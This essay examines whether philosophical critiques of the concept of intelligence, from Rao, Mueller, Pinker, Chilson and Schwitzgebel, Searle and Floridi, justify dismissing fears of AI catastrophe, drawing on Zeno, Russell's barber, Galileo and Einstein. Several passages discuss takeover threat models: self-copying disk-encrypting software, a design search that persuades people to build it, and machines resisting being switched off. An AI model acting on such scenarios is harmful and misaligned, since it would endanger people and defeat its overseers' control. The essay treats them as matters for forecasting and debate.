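Infectious diseases killed people long before anyone could define life. Biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive, yet the smallpox virus killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. People also often explained disease badly. In 1348 the medical faculty of Paris blamed the Black Death on air corrupted by a conjunction of planets three years earlier, and refuting that theory would not have made anyone safer from the plague.

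These cases are a little too easy, because everyone could see the dead. They show that an event can happen even when people's concept of it is confused, but the question about AI is whether such confusion should affect what people expect beforehand. The port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, is a better comparison. In 1377 it began to make travellers from plague areas wait a month before entering. Its officials had no sound theory of contagion, but they had reason to think that plague arrived with travellers, and they could forecast on that basis. However, they had seen earlier outbreaks. No one has seen an AI catastrophe, so anyone who forecasts one needs to rely on some other pattern.

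Bertrand Russell gives the example of two glasses of water that look exactly alike, though one is safe to drink and the other is full of typhoid bacilli. Without a microscope, people can infer the difference only from what happens to the drinkers. Russell used the example to show how vague our knowledge is, but it also shows that a difference people can't detect can still harm them.

Zeno of Elea, who lived in the fifth century BC, is a harder case because he claimed to find contradictions in motion. To cross a room, a runner must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. Zeno argued that nobody can finish an endless series of tasks, so the runner never arrives. He also argued that an arrow in flight fills a space exactly its own length at each instant, so it isn't moving at that instant, and that if time consists of instants, the arrow never moves.

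The usual reply to the puzzle about the runner is that infinitely many distances can have a finite sum:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

After *n* steps the runner has covered 1 − 1/2ⁿ of the room, which gets as close to the whole as one likes. At a steady speed each step takes half as long as the one before, so the whole series takes a finite time. Mathematicians did not have a rigorous account of such sums until the nineteenth century, and some philosophers still doubt that the sum explains how anyone completes an endless series of tasks. Bertrand Russell and others answered the arrow paradox by saying that to move is to be in different places at different times, so the arrow can move even though it goes nowhere within a single instant.

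For more than two thousand years, people lacked a fully satisfactory account of motion, but archers could still hit their targets. A soldier who could not answer Zeno still had good reason to avoid an arrow, and he could tell that Zeno had made a mistake somewhere because arrows plainly move. Nobody can use observation in this way to check an argument about machines that do not yet exist. If such an argument contains a mistake as hard to find as Zeno's, people might believe the argument for a long time.

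### Contradiction and vagueness

Sometimes logic does settle what exists. Suppose someone reports that a man in the village is a barber who shaves all and only the men of the village who do not shave themselves. Bertrand Russell made this puzzle famous. Let *b* be the barber, and let *S*(*x*, *y*) mean that *x* shaves *y*. Then for every man *y* in the village,

*S*(*b*, *y*) if and only if not-*S*(*y*, *y*).

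The barber is one of the men in the village, so we can put *b* in place of *y*:

*S*(*b*, *b*) if and only if not-*S*(*b*, *b*).

If a barber lives in a village and shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves, then he shaves himself if and only if he doesn't. So we can tell by logic alone that there is no such barber.

The word "shave" is slightly vague, since trimming a beard may or may not count, but this doesn't affect the proof. However we define the word, the barber must shave himself if and only if he does not. By contrast, the question of whether a man with forty hairs is bald disappears once we agree on a number. This suggests that we can tell contradiction from vagueness by making the words precise in each way people might reasonably intend and checking whether the problem remains. If the description is contradictory on only some of these readings, the hypothesis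 may still be true on the others.

These cases support rejecting a hypothesis because it contradicts itself, but not because its wording is vague. Many things can fit a vague description, and some of them may be deadly, whereas nothing can fit a contradictory one. A contradiction is false rather than meaningless, so its denial is true. A critic who finds one in a forecast of disaster has therefore given a good reason not to fear the disaster as described.

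This can lower a forecast much further than the discovery that an argument is worthless. Suppose someone would give a hypothesis a probability of 17% if it were coherent, but is 95% sure that it contradicts itself. If it does, it has no chance of being true, so his credence should be

0.05 × 0.17 = 0.0085,

or a little under 1%, compared with the 2% that remained in the earlier worked example. The result here depends heavily on how sure he is of the contradiction. Anyone can check the proof about the barber in a minute, but a long philosophical argument that some kind of machine is impossible deserves less trust, and Zeno's example is a reason to be careful with the 95%.

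The proof also rules out less than it may seem to. A man who shaves all and only the *other* men of the village who do not shave themselves is possible, and so is a barber who lives in the next village. People who feared the man with the razor would have the same reason to fear him after learning that nobody could fit the original description. Some critics claim to find a contradiction in scenarios of AI catastrophe. Even if they are right, they still have to ask whether a small change to the scenario would remove the contradiction and leave the danger.

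### Galileo and Einstein

Two famous pieces of conceptual work in physics seem to be exceptions to the rule, because each changed what people expected to observe without finding a contradiction as plain as the one in the barber paradox.

In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo attacked the Aristotelian view that heavier bodies fall faster. Suppose a large stone falls at a speed of eight and a small one at a speed of four, and someone ties them together. On the Aristotelian view, the small stone should slow the large one, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair weighs more than the large stone alone, so it should also fall at more than eight. Galileo concluded that large and small bodies of the same density fall equally fast.

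Philosophers disagree about how much of Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies came from observation. James Robert Brown thinks that Galileo learned something about nature by thought alone, since he used no new data. John Norton replies that thought experiments are arguments in picturesque form, and that anything we learn about the world from them has to come from premises that rest on experience. Tamar Szabó Gendler points out that a stubborn Aristotelian could avoid Galileo's conclusion, for instance by denying that two stones tied together count as one body. She thinks the imagined case persuades us because it draws on knowledge of ordinary objects that we have never put into words.

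Norton seems to be right about at least one premise. Galileo assumed that a slower body always holds back a faster one when they are joined, but this is false of skydivers. Two people strapped together weigh about twice as much as one but meet less than twice the air resistance at any given speed, so they fall faster than either would alone. Instructors release a small parachute to slow the pair down. The premise works when air resistance is negligible, but we can't learn that from logic. The argument also doesn't show that iron and wood fall alike. If iron fell faster, iron tied to wood could fall at some speed in between without contradiction. Physicists had to test by experiment whether different materials fall alike, and they are still testing it with greater precision.

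Einstein's case is similar. Before 1905, physicists assumed that two events that happen at the same time for one person happen at the same time for everybody. Einstein asked how anyone could establish that two distant events were simultaneous, and proposed a method using light signals. In his later illustration, lightning strikes both ends of a moving train. A man standing beside the track, halfway between the two strikes, sees both flashes at once. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving towards one flash, so she sees it first. If light travels at the same speed for both, she has to conclude that the strike at that end came first.

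The argument depends on that "if", because a universe with a single time for everyone is not contradictory, and Newton's physics describes one. Einstein's assumption about light came from a well-tested theory of electricity and magnetism and from failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the medium thought to carry light. Norton has traced Einstein's suspicion of the old concept of simultaneity to his reading of David Hume and Ernst Mach, who wanted concepts to be grounded in experience. Hans Reichenbach argued that even Einstein's method contains a convention, because nobody can measure light's one-way travel time without first setting the distant clock. Others, including David Malament, have denied that the choice of convention is so free.

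Whichever of them is right about the convention, Einstein's theory made predictions that could have failed. One is that a moving clock runs slow compared with clocks at rest. In 1971 two American scientists flew atomic clocks around the world on airliners, and the differences from the clocks at home agreed with relativity within the accuracy of the experiment. Jaynes counts Einstein among the scientists who found the right hypothesis through an educated imagination, but adds that such people treat what they imagine as tentative until observation tests it.

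Galileo and Einstein each showed that some beliefs could not all be true, and it took observation to establish which to give up. A critic of AI risk may be in the same position if the contradiction he finds in a forecast depends on a further assumption, such as a theory of what any mind must be like. He has then shown that either the forecast or the theory is wrong, and he still has to give a reason to keep the theory.

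## The argument that intelligence is too ill-defined to fear

Rao, a writer on technology, centers his case against fear of AI on a theory of what any mind must be like. His essay seems to date from about 2022, since its examples of modern AI are the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E 2. It is the most developed version of the argument that intelligence is too ill-defined to fear, but only part of it is about definitions. The rest is about how minds come into existence, and a critic can make such claims without committing the Philosopher's Fallacy.

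### Rao's case against "special" fears

Rao accepts that AI poses what he calls normal engineering risks, such as drones that kill more efficiently than missiles, or a faulty software update that causes pile-ups across a whole fleet of cars. He puts nuclear weapons in the same category and says they can end the world, so a normal risk in his sense can still be enormous. He rejects only "special" fears, which treat AI as a different kind of danger from bridges and toxic chemicals. His main example is the fear that a self-improving general intelligence will emerge and destroy us.

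He thinks these fears come from "hyperanthropomorphic projection", in which people take a trait they perceive in themselves, imagine a "super" version of it, and attribute that to a machine. The traits he has in mind are sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence. He calls them "pseudo-traits" because he thinks the words refer to something real, but so badly that whatever people say with them is essentially nonsense.

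Rao takes the term "philosophical nonsense" from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's best-known example, from *The Concept of Mind* (1949), a visitor tours the colleges, libraries and playing fields of Oxford and then asks where the university is. The question is grammatical, but the visitor wrongly assumes that the university is another building. Rao's own example is "water is triangular", a readable sentence that means nothing. He thinks people can write whole books about superintelligence without noticing a fault like this, because their sentences are grammatical.

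He compares someone who plans for the future with such words to a sailor who has an old map marked "here be dragons" and packs spears and magic spells. The sea is dangerous, since it has storms and sharks, and a spear may help against a shark, but only by luck.

Rao exempts philosophers who use the words in narrower senses, such as Ned Block on consciousness and Michael Bratman on intention. He compares them to alchemists who did real chemistry despite a poor vocabulary. He criticizes informal talk, which he estimates makes up about 90% of popular discussion of AI.

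Rao also objects to inferring that superintelligence makes sense from the fact that a program looks 30 moves ahead at Go, where a person looks two. A printed bus timetable "thinks" 1,000 moves ahead, and nobody considers it a genius. One reader answered that a timetable cannot adjust when somebody closes a road. That is true, and it is a reason to look for the ability to adjust in a machine instead of counting moves, but counting moves still doesn't show that superintelligence makes sense.

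Rao then sets two conditions for the fear to be coherent. There must be something it is like to be the system, and its experience must give it a stronger grip on reality than we have in at least one respect. The phrase "something it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Rao complains that people who fear AI argue endlessly about how far machines will surpass us but never show that there is anything it is like to be such a machine.

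He leaves open whether a computer could meet the first condition. He imagines replacing a salamander's brain cells, one at a time, with silicon circuits that do the same job. He can think of no good reason why the salamander's experience must disappear along the way, or why it can't. He does not believe in "strong AI", John Searle's name for the view that the right computation is enough for a mind, but he grants it for the sake of argument.

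Rao thinks today's systems lack "worldlike" experience. A child learns to separate itself from everything else because there is a world to experience. A robot might do something similar, since it occupies a particular place and has a body that it may try to protect. But Rao says that text and pictures from the internet are not about anything in the way an infant's visual field is about the world. He concludes that there is nothing it is like to be GPT-3. At most it might have a dreamlike jumble of experience, which could make it dangerous in the way a psychotic stranger with a brick is dangerous.

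Near the end he concedes that someone could train an AI on vast amounts of structured sensory data, perhaps in a robot body. He even allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGoZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. If developers took this approach far enough, aligning the system's goals with ours might become a coherent problem that deserved special attention. He thinks getting that far is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

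### What readers asked him

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who said that he had only skimmed the essay, thought this concession gave away the argument. He compared it to a kind of talk he had heard before, in which the speaker says that today's models will never become generally intelligent, so worrying is silly, and then recommends another line of research that will get there. If powerful AI needs a robot body, Byrnes said, people are perfectly capable of building robots. He asked Rao which of three things he believed about such an AI:

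- Nobody will ever build it.
- It will not want to crush humanity.
- It will not be able to crush humanity.

Byrnes rejected all three. He said that "never" is a very long time, that nobody has solved the alignment problem, and that engineers will eventually be able to run many copies of something like the mathematician John von Neumann's brain at 100 times the speed. He doesn't mention intelligence in his questions. He does use the word "want", which Rao could call another pseudo-trait, but it is easy to avoid by asking whether the system will act in ways that destroy humanity.

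Rao replied that his own route to such an AI involved many very unlikely developments, though he agreed that "forever" is a long time. He mostly defended the third answer, saying that 100 times the computing power does not make a system 100 times as effective in the world. He suspected that the returns level off and that humans are already near the limit, which might be why evolution has not produced anything smarter. He compared dealing with such an AI to dealing with sharks or the virus that causes Covid-19.

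This is an argument about the world, and a forecaster should take it into account. It raises the chance of a technical plateau, one of the survival stories described by Cappelen and colleagues. But the evidence from evolution is weak. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight and uses roughly a fifth of its energy at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Evolution may have stopped for reasons like these, which do not apply to a data centre. The comparison with Covid-19 is also less comforting than Rao seems to intend, since the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

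Another reader challenged the idea of a normal risk. As the least that people should worry about, he described software no cleverer than a human hacker that copies itself and encrypts the disks of most of the world's computers. Rao answered that normal engineering could handle it. The reader objected that engineers learned to handle reactor meltdowns because humanity survived each one and could change its methods, whereas humanity might not recover from a failure of this kind. Deciding which words are nonsense doesn't help to answer the factual question of whether humanity would recover.

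Elsewhere a reader denied that the fear had ever depended on pseudo-traits. He argued that a sufficiently powerful search is dangerous whether or not it is conscious. Evolution, for example, has no mind but still produces deadly viruses. He imagined a computer that uses 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ operations to search for a robot design, simulating what each design would do to the world and picking the one whose effects come closest to some target. The chosen design would be extremely good at reaching the target, which might include persuading people to build it.

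No computer could run that search, since the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The reader knew this, and said it was the reason intelligence matters. He used "intelligence" to mean the ability to reduce the number of possibilities a search has to cover. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ possible designs, about a trillion, and only one works. A blind search needs about 550 billion attempts on average. Each bit of reliable guidance halves the number of candidates, so 30 bits leave 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the search then needs about 500 attempts.

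His reply shows that one can describe a danger from AI without invoking sentience, consciousness or a self, but not that the danger is likely. He admitted that current systems were not very intelligent by his measure, and said it was an empirical question whether some future method would do better. Viruses are also an imperfect comparison, because a virus that kills all its hosts dies out with them, a limitation he thought an artificial search need not have.

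### Which steps commit the fallacy

One can reduce Rao's argument to four steps:

1. "General intelligence" and similar words are nonsense as people usually use them.
2. They make sense only when applied to something that it is like something to be.
3. A system can become such a thing only through worldlike experience, which models that learn from internet data do not have.
4. So special fears of AI deserve about as much attention as the fear of ghosts.

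Step 1 is an undercutting defeater, so by itself it can only take away a reason for fear. But Rao also claims that our existing fears are "more than good enough to cover all eventualities". That is a prediction, and faults in other people's vocabulary are not evidence for it. Unless step 3 can support the prediction, Rao commits the Philosopher's Fallacy.

His comparison with ghosts hides the gap in his argument. Most people who dismiss ghosts do so because others have looked for them for centuries and found draughts, mice and fraud, and the poor definition of "ectoplasm" has little to do with it.

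Another of Rao's comparisons weakens his argument. He likens the pseudo-traits to dark matter, saying there is probably something real behind the name but nobody understands it well. Astronomers don't know what dark matter is, yet they can estimate how much of it a galaxy cluster contains and predict how strongly the cluster will bend light.

Step 2 is a claim in the philosophy of mind. It may be true, but it affects what we should call a machine more than what we should expect the machine to do. Ryle himself would probably have rejected it. He held that a person's intelligence lies in how he does things, not in a hidden inner process. A clown's skill, for instance, is in the way he trips and tumbles. On Ryle's view, we can tell whether a performance is intelligent by seeing how the performer copes when circumstances change, and we could observe a machine in the same way.

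Step 3 is a claim about how minds must be built, so Rao does not commit the fallacy here. The claim becomes relevant to the forecast if we add the premise that a system without worldlike experience cannot act effectively enough to threaten humanity. Rao seems to accept this premise, since he says that internet data could not give rise to agent-like "super" behaviour. Later systems give some reason to doubt it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

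Rao could answer that developers no longer train models only on text and pictures from the internet. They also let models learn by trial and error on tasks such as programming, which he might say gives a model a small world of its own, as Go did for AlphaGoZero. But that would mean developers are already some way along the route he considered about as likely as ghosts.

We can work out how much step 3 matters. Let *a* be the probability of catastrophe if worldlike experience is unnecessary, *r* the probability that it is necessary, and *b* the probability that developers provide it anyway. Suppose also that a system with worldlike experience is exactly as dangerous as one that never needed it. Then

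P(catastrophe) = *a* × [(1 − *r*) + *r* × *b*].

If *r* is 60% and *b* is 50%, the bracket is 0.7, so accepting that Rao is probably right about worldlike experience lowers the forecast by 30%. If *b* is close to zero, as he thinks, the forecast falls by about 60%. The disagreement is therefore largely about *b*, which depends on what developers will be able and willing to build. Rao supports his low estimate of *b* with his comparison with ghosts, but gives little evidence for it.

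The restatement test separates the parts of his case in the same way. The prediction "By 2100, computer systems will have killed nearly everyone" contains none of the pseudo-traits, so step 1 doesn't apply to it. His claims about worldlike experience and diminishing returns do apply, because they are reasons to think computer systems will not become powerful enough to do this.

One reader told Rao that safety researchers could explain their problem in as much detail as he liked without using the word "intelligence". Another asked for such an explanation, as long as it didn't replace the word with an even bigger undefined abstraction. That condition is reasonable because, as Rao points out, people use "intention" for both thermostats and godlike machines, as though evidence about the first were evidence about the second.

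### General intelligence as an illusion

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, makes a more political version of the argument in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Its subtitle describes AGI as "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". In an earlier version, the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), he objects that people attribute human goals, desires and an urge for self-preservation to machines. He also objects that they assume a machine with superior calculating power would gain unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions, which he considers unrealistic.

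He thinks the myth of an all-powerful AGI draws attention and money away from the immediate risks of particular applications. He also worries that the fear it causes could lead to overregulation and central control of the digital economy.

The restatement test gives a different result for each objection. If the forecast is that computer systems will gain control of weapons and essential industries and that most people will die as a result, the objection about calculation still applies and may be strong. A machine that can design a better missile still needs materials, factories and people who follow its instructions to build one. The materials and factories can fail, and the people can refuse. Mueller can make this point without taking any view on what "AGI" means.

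The objection is strongest against *unlimited* control, but a catastrophe requires much less. No dictator has had unlimited power, yet several have killed millions of people. Only part of the objection about human motives still applies after the restatement. It may mean that we should not call a program's target a desire, which is a point about wording. If it instead means that machines will not resist when people try to switch them off, it is a prediction that we can test on existing systems.

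Mueller's policy conclusion also depends on more than the claim that AGI is an illusion. Attention to AGI is a distraction only if the dangers people associate with it are remote, or if governments cannot deal with both those dangers and immediate risks at once. A regulator that stopped using the term "AGI" would still have to decide what to do about software that breaks into power stations.

The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further than calling AGI an illusion. Asked in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more* whether larger models would lead to AGI, he replied that the question was probably ill-conceived, because he thinks "the concept of 'general intelligence' is meaningless". He distinguishes this concept from *g*, the statistical factor that psychologists use to summarise how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

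In that passage Pinker rejects a question without predicting that AI will be harmless, so the charge doesn't apply to him there. It would apply to a reader who took his answer as reassurance. One can restate the question as whether larger models will be able to do nearly every job a person can do at a computer. This version is still somewhat vague, but its answer doesn't depend on whether general intelligence exists.

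Pinker also says it makes no sense in science to set a single permanent benchmark for an empirical question, because researchers need more sensitive tests as they learn more. This is good advice for people who distrust the concept of general intelligence but still want to know what machines can do.

### Strange intelligence

Someone can agree that the concept of intelligence is faulty but draw a very different lesson from that. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model of intelligence, which places all intelligent beings at least roughly on a single scale. On this model, AI climbs from narrow programs to human-level AGI and then to superintelligence. Talk of an "intelligence explosion" often relies on such a scale too.

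They find several faults in the term "human-level". The standard shifts, since people treated mastery of chess as a peak of human intellect until machines achieved it. It is vague, because nobody can say how many failures at counting cancel out a superhuman knowledge of books. It is also arguably unprincipled. Humans cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they might fall short by a dolphin's standard because they cannot communicate by echolocation.

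They replace the scale with a definition of intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. An intelligence is more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. They argue that any way of combining the enormous number of goals and environments into one number is arbitrary.

Which of two systems ranks as more intelligent can depend on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose system P scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in dealing with everyday situations, while system Q scores 50 and 60. If the two abilities count equally, P averages 60 and Q averages 55. If mathematics counts for 30% of the total, P gets 48 and Q gets 57. Q ranks higher whenever mathematics counts for less than 3/7 of the total, or about 43%, and nothing about P and Q determines what the weight should be.

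But suppose system R scores 95 and 80. R beats both on every possible weighting. So one system can be more intelligent than another even without a single scale, provided it does better at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that is close to this. It describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This doesn't require a single number, though people would still have to agree on a list of domains.

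Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a system will appear. They expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities in some areas and surprising failures in others, because machines work so differently from brains. They think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as that difference lasts. This is a prediction that could be wrong, not a claim that the idea of such a system is incoherent.

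The argument is also not very reassuring, because a system that surpasses everyone at hacking and persuasion could do great harm even if it could not fold a shirt. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that people may be caught off guard if they wait for a machine that behaves just like a human as a sign that superintelligence is coming. If she is right, the fault in the concept is a reason to watch machines more carefully, though it leaves open how dangerous they are.

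Their view also changes how to interpret a machine's mistakes. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Critics such as Gary Marcus have taken these failures to show that the programs' learning is superficial. But a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the failures to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

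They apply the same standard to enthusiasts. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but we can infer much less from a machine's high score than from a person's because, as Chalmers pointed out, abilities that go together in humans may not go together in machines.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that a single task, or a small range of tasks, is not enough to establish whether a system has general ability. This doesn't mean that no success or failure counts as evidence, so claims about general ability can still be tested. If a system failed at most of a large and varied set of tasks, that would show its abilities were narrow.

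### What measurement adds

Tests from 2026 fit this picture of uneven ability. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games, after its success in mathematics. The company then changed two settings in the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model remembers. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other let it compress a long history. Its scores tripled. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

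In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that a newer OpenAI model scored 62.7% on the organisation's standard harness, at a cost of $26,000. The same model scored 99.9% on a second harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing memory. The best score by a leading model had been about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March.

The two September figures are useful for different purposes. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same help. The higher figure is a better guide to how dangerous a system could become, because an attacker will give it the best software available. Critics who cite a low score and enthusiasts who cite a high one should therefore say which harness produced it.

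A benchmark also depends on ideas about what is worth measuring. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes ARC-AGI-3 as a challenge to adapt to new interactive environments, and plots each system's performance against its cost, on the grounds that true intelligence involves solving problems efficiently. The scores would still show how many of these games each system can complete, and at what price, even if Pinker or Rao disputed that account of intelligence. Forecasters have a separate reason to consider cost, since it limits how many copies of a system people can afford to run.

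Rankings of the best models also depend on the test. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. At the end of that month, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology site, ranked Carbon first and Fable 5.2 eighth. That ranking comes from Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, so it measures what people prefer. On Arena's separate list for web design, Fable 5.2 came first and Carbon fourth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect these differences, which don't prevent people from using either model.

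None of these results has settled whether AGI exists. In early 2026, four researchers argued in *Nature* that it does. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they believe that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" once we clear away some confusions and compare machines fairly with people. Salvaggio (2026) replied in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that they rely on functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, not what it is made of.

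This dispute is largely about what should count as intelligence. Salvaggio's title allows that language models can do things without thought, so he and the four researchers could agree on how a model will perform on every task and still disagree on whether it is AGI. The argument resumed in September over GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI.

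Two days before those scores came out, OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level. In the 2025 version of the framework, a model could reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. That description doesn't mention "intelligence", and OpenAI did not have to decide whether Astra was AGI before restricting access to the model's most powerful cyber abilities. However, the classification is the company's own judgement, and the ability to break into computers is far short of the ability to kill everyone.

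PYMNTS later reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing, and that OpenAI would offer it only to approved security customers. Someone who thinks intelligence is a meaningless concept can still check those flaws one by one. The number doesn't show whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such a model, or whether it would ever attack anyone without a person telling it to.

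## The argument that machines do not understand or want anything

The philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) held that no computer would ever set out to destroy us of its own accord, because computers do not want anything. He based this on a claim about what computers are, not on the difficulty of defining intelligence, and he had defended that claim since 1980 with one of the best-known thought experiments in recent philosophy.

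### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass him questions written in Chinese. He follows the instructions for each string of symbols and passes back other strings, which are good answers. The people outside conclude that someone in the room understands Chinese, but Searle does not understand a word.

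Like him, a computer running the same program only matches and rearranges symbols by their shapes. So if following the program does not make him understand Chinese, it does not make the computer understand it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle aimed this argument at "strong AI", the view that Rao also rejects. Searle did not object to "weak AI", which only uses computers to simulate mental abilities.

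In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) argued only that running a program is not enough to make a machine think. People often take him to have argued that no machine can think, but he said that human beings are biological machines that think, and that for all we know someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes.

Many philosophers reject even that. Some reply that the man is one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the book and the symbols, may understand Chinese although he does not. David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. The neurons would wrongly think it implausible that squirting chemicals at one another could add up to somebody who understands English.

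Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness and intentionality, which is the way a mental state can be about something, as a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support the restated conclusion. A robot could perhaps have the desires of a dog without understanding any language. The man in the room has desires even though he does not understand Chinese, so the thought experiment would have to be adapted to show anything about whether machines want things.

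### The 2014 essay

In October 2014 Searle published "What Your Computer Can't Know" in *The New York Review of Books*. It was a review of two books, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution*. One can set out its argument against Bostrom in four steps:

1. Except when a conscious being does it, computation exists only relative to someone who interprets it.
2. So computers have no beliefs, desires or motives of their own.
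3. A superintelligence could maliciously set out to destroy us only if its malice were real, which would require consciousness.
4. So the prospect of superintelligent computers killing us all by themselves "is not a real danger".

Searle explained the first step with a pocket calculator. A person adding 2 and 2 is doing addition whatever anyone else thinks, but the electrical changes in a calculator count as addition only because people interpret them that way. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), a blog post that quotes the passage at length, calls this "rather like a semantic quibble".

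This argument may make a serious point about minds, but it doesn't help predict what machines will do. Searle said that the electrical changes in a computer are independent of any observer, and a computer affects the world only through those changes. If an autopilot's circuits swing the rudder the wrong way, the plane turns, even if nobody is left to interpret the circuits as computing anything.

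According to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Searle found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they recognised. But he called the idea of computers setting out on their own to destroy us unrealistic, "because the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations".

Levine gives a sympathetic version of this argument in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*. On this account, a computer no more knows or cares what it is doing than a table knows that it is holding up the computer. It will not want to defy us, because it will not want anything, and it will not object to instructions that keep us in charge. Levine concludes that our best computers are no more likely to rise up than our best tables and chairs. This conclusion goes further than saying that computers lack desires,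 because it predicts how they will behave.

The dispute is about the prediction "It will not set out to destroy us," which can mean two things. The first is that no felt desire will lie behind whatever the machine does. This follows from the absence of desires, but the machine could still destroy us. The second is that the machine will not act as if it wanted to destroy us, meaning that it will not choose actions that lead to our destruction and find new ones when people block the first. This would be reassuring, but it does not follow from the absence of desires. The argument looks sound only if the reader accepts the prediction in the first sense and then relies on it in the second.

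If this is Searle's whole argument, he commits the Philosopher's Fallacy. He finds that people who speak of a computer's motives have confused an interpretation with a fact, and from this he concludes that an event is unrealistic. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum made much the same complaint in a discussion titled *Searle vs Bostrom*. Searle had compared a spell-checking program with human thought, and the reader answered that the comparison doesn't show that computers could never have "motivation" in the sense Bostrom's argument requires.

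### Floridi and Hanna

Luciano Floridi, the other philosopher whose book Searle reviewed, also thinks fear of superintelligence is misplaced. His essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* (*Aeon*, May 2016) compares the future of AI to a dark room. People can panic about the monsters in it, or turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture.

Floridi made the case at more length a year earlier, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (H.A.L. stands for "Humanity At Large"). He says that true AI is logically possible but "utterly implausible", because we have no idea how to begin engineering it and understand little about our own brains. He accepts that we would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but says the same of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He also warns against extrapolation, citing a joke from *The Economist*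 that turkeys, which had more than doubled in weight since 1929, would be as big as people within 150 years.

These are reasons to doubt that a superintelligence will arrive, and none of them is an example of the fallacy. Floridi backed his scepticism with a bet. He offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal before July 2018 in a well-known contest for conversing like a human, but no program did.

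Floridi also has an argument that is closer to Searle's. He says that digital technologies outperform us at more and more tasks while being no cleverer than a toaster. They do things better without thinking better, as a dishwasher does when it washes the dishes, and he infers that "any apocalyptic vision of AI is just silly". In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, a column in the *Financial Times*, he says that the chess computer Deep Blue lacked even the intelligence of a mouse. Yet Deep Blue beat the world champion. If machines can outperform us without thinking, we learn little about what they might do by showing that they do not think.

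Floridi himself has come close to saying this. After the review, he wrote to The New York Review of Books that the pressing problem was what our environments are enabling digital systems to achieve, not whether they can think or know, "for they cannot". His later *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* describes AI as successful agency without intelligence. On that description, a forecaster should ask how much such agency can achieve, and comparing AI to a toaster does little to answer that question.

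The philosopher Robert Hanna (2024) makes a more sweeping claim in *The Myth of AI, Existential Threat, Why The Myth Persists*, that no digital technology will ever equal or exceed human mental powers, even in principle. The essay reappeared in August 2026 as a film, Against Professional Philosophy's *The Myth of AI* (2026), which the website acknowledges was made with AI.

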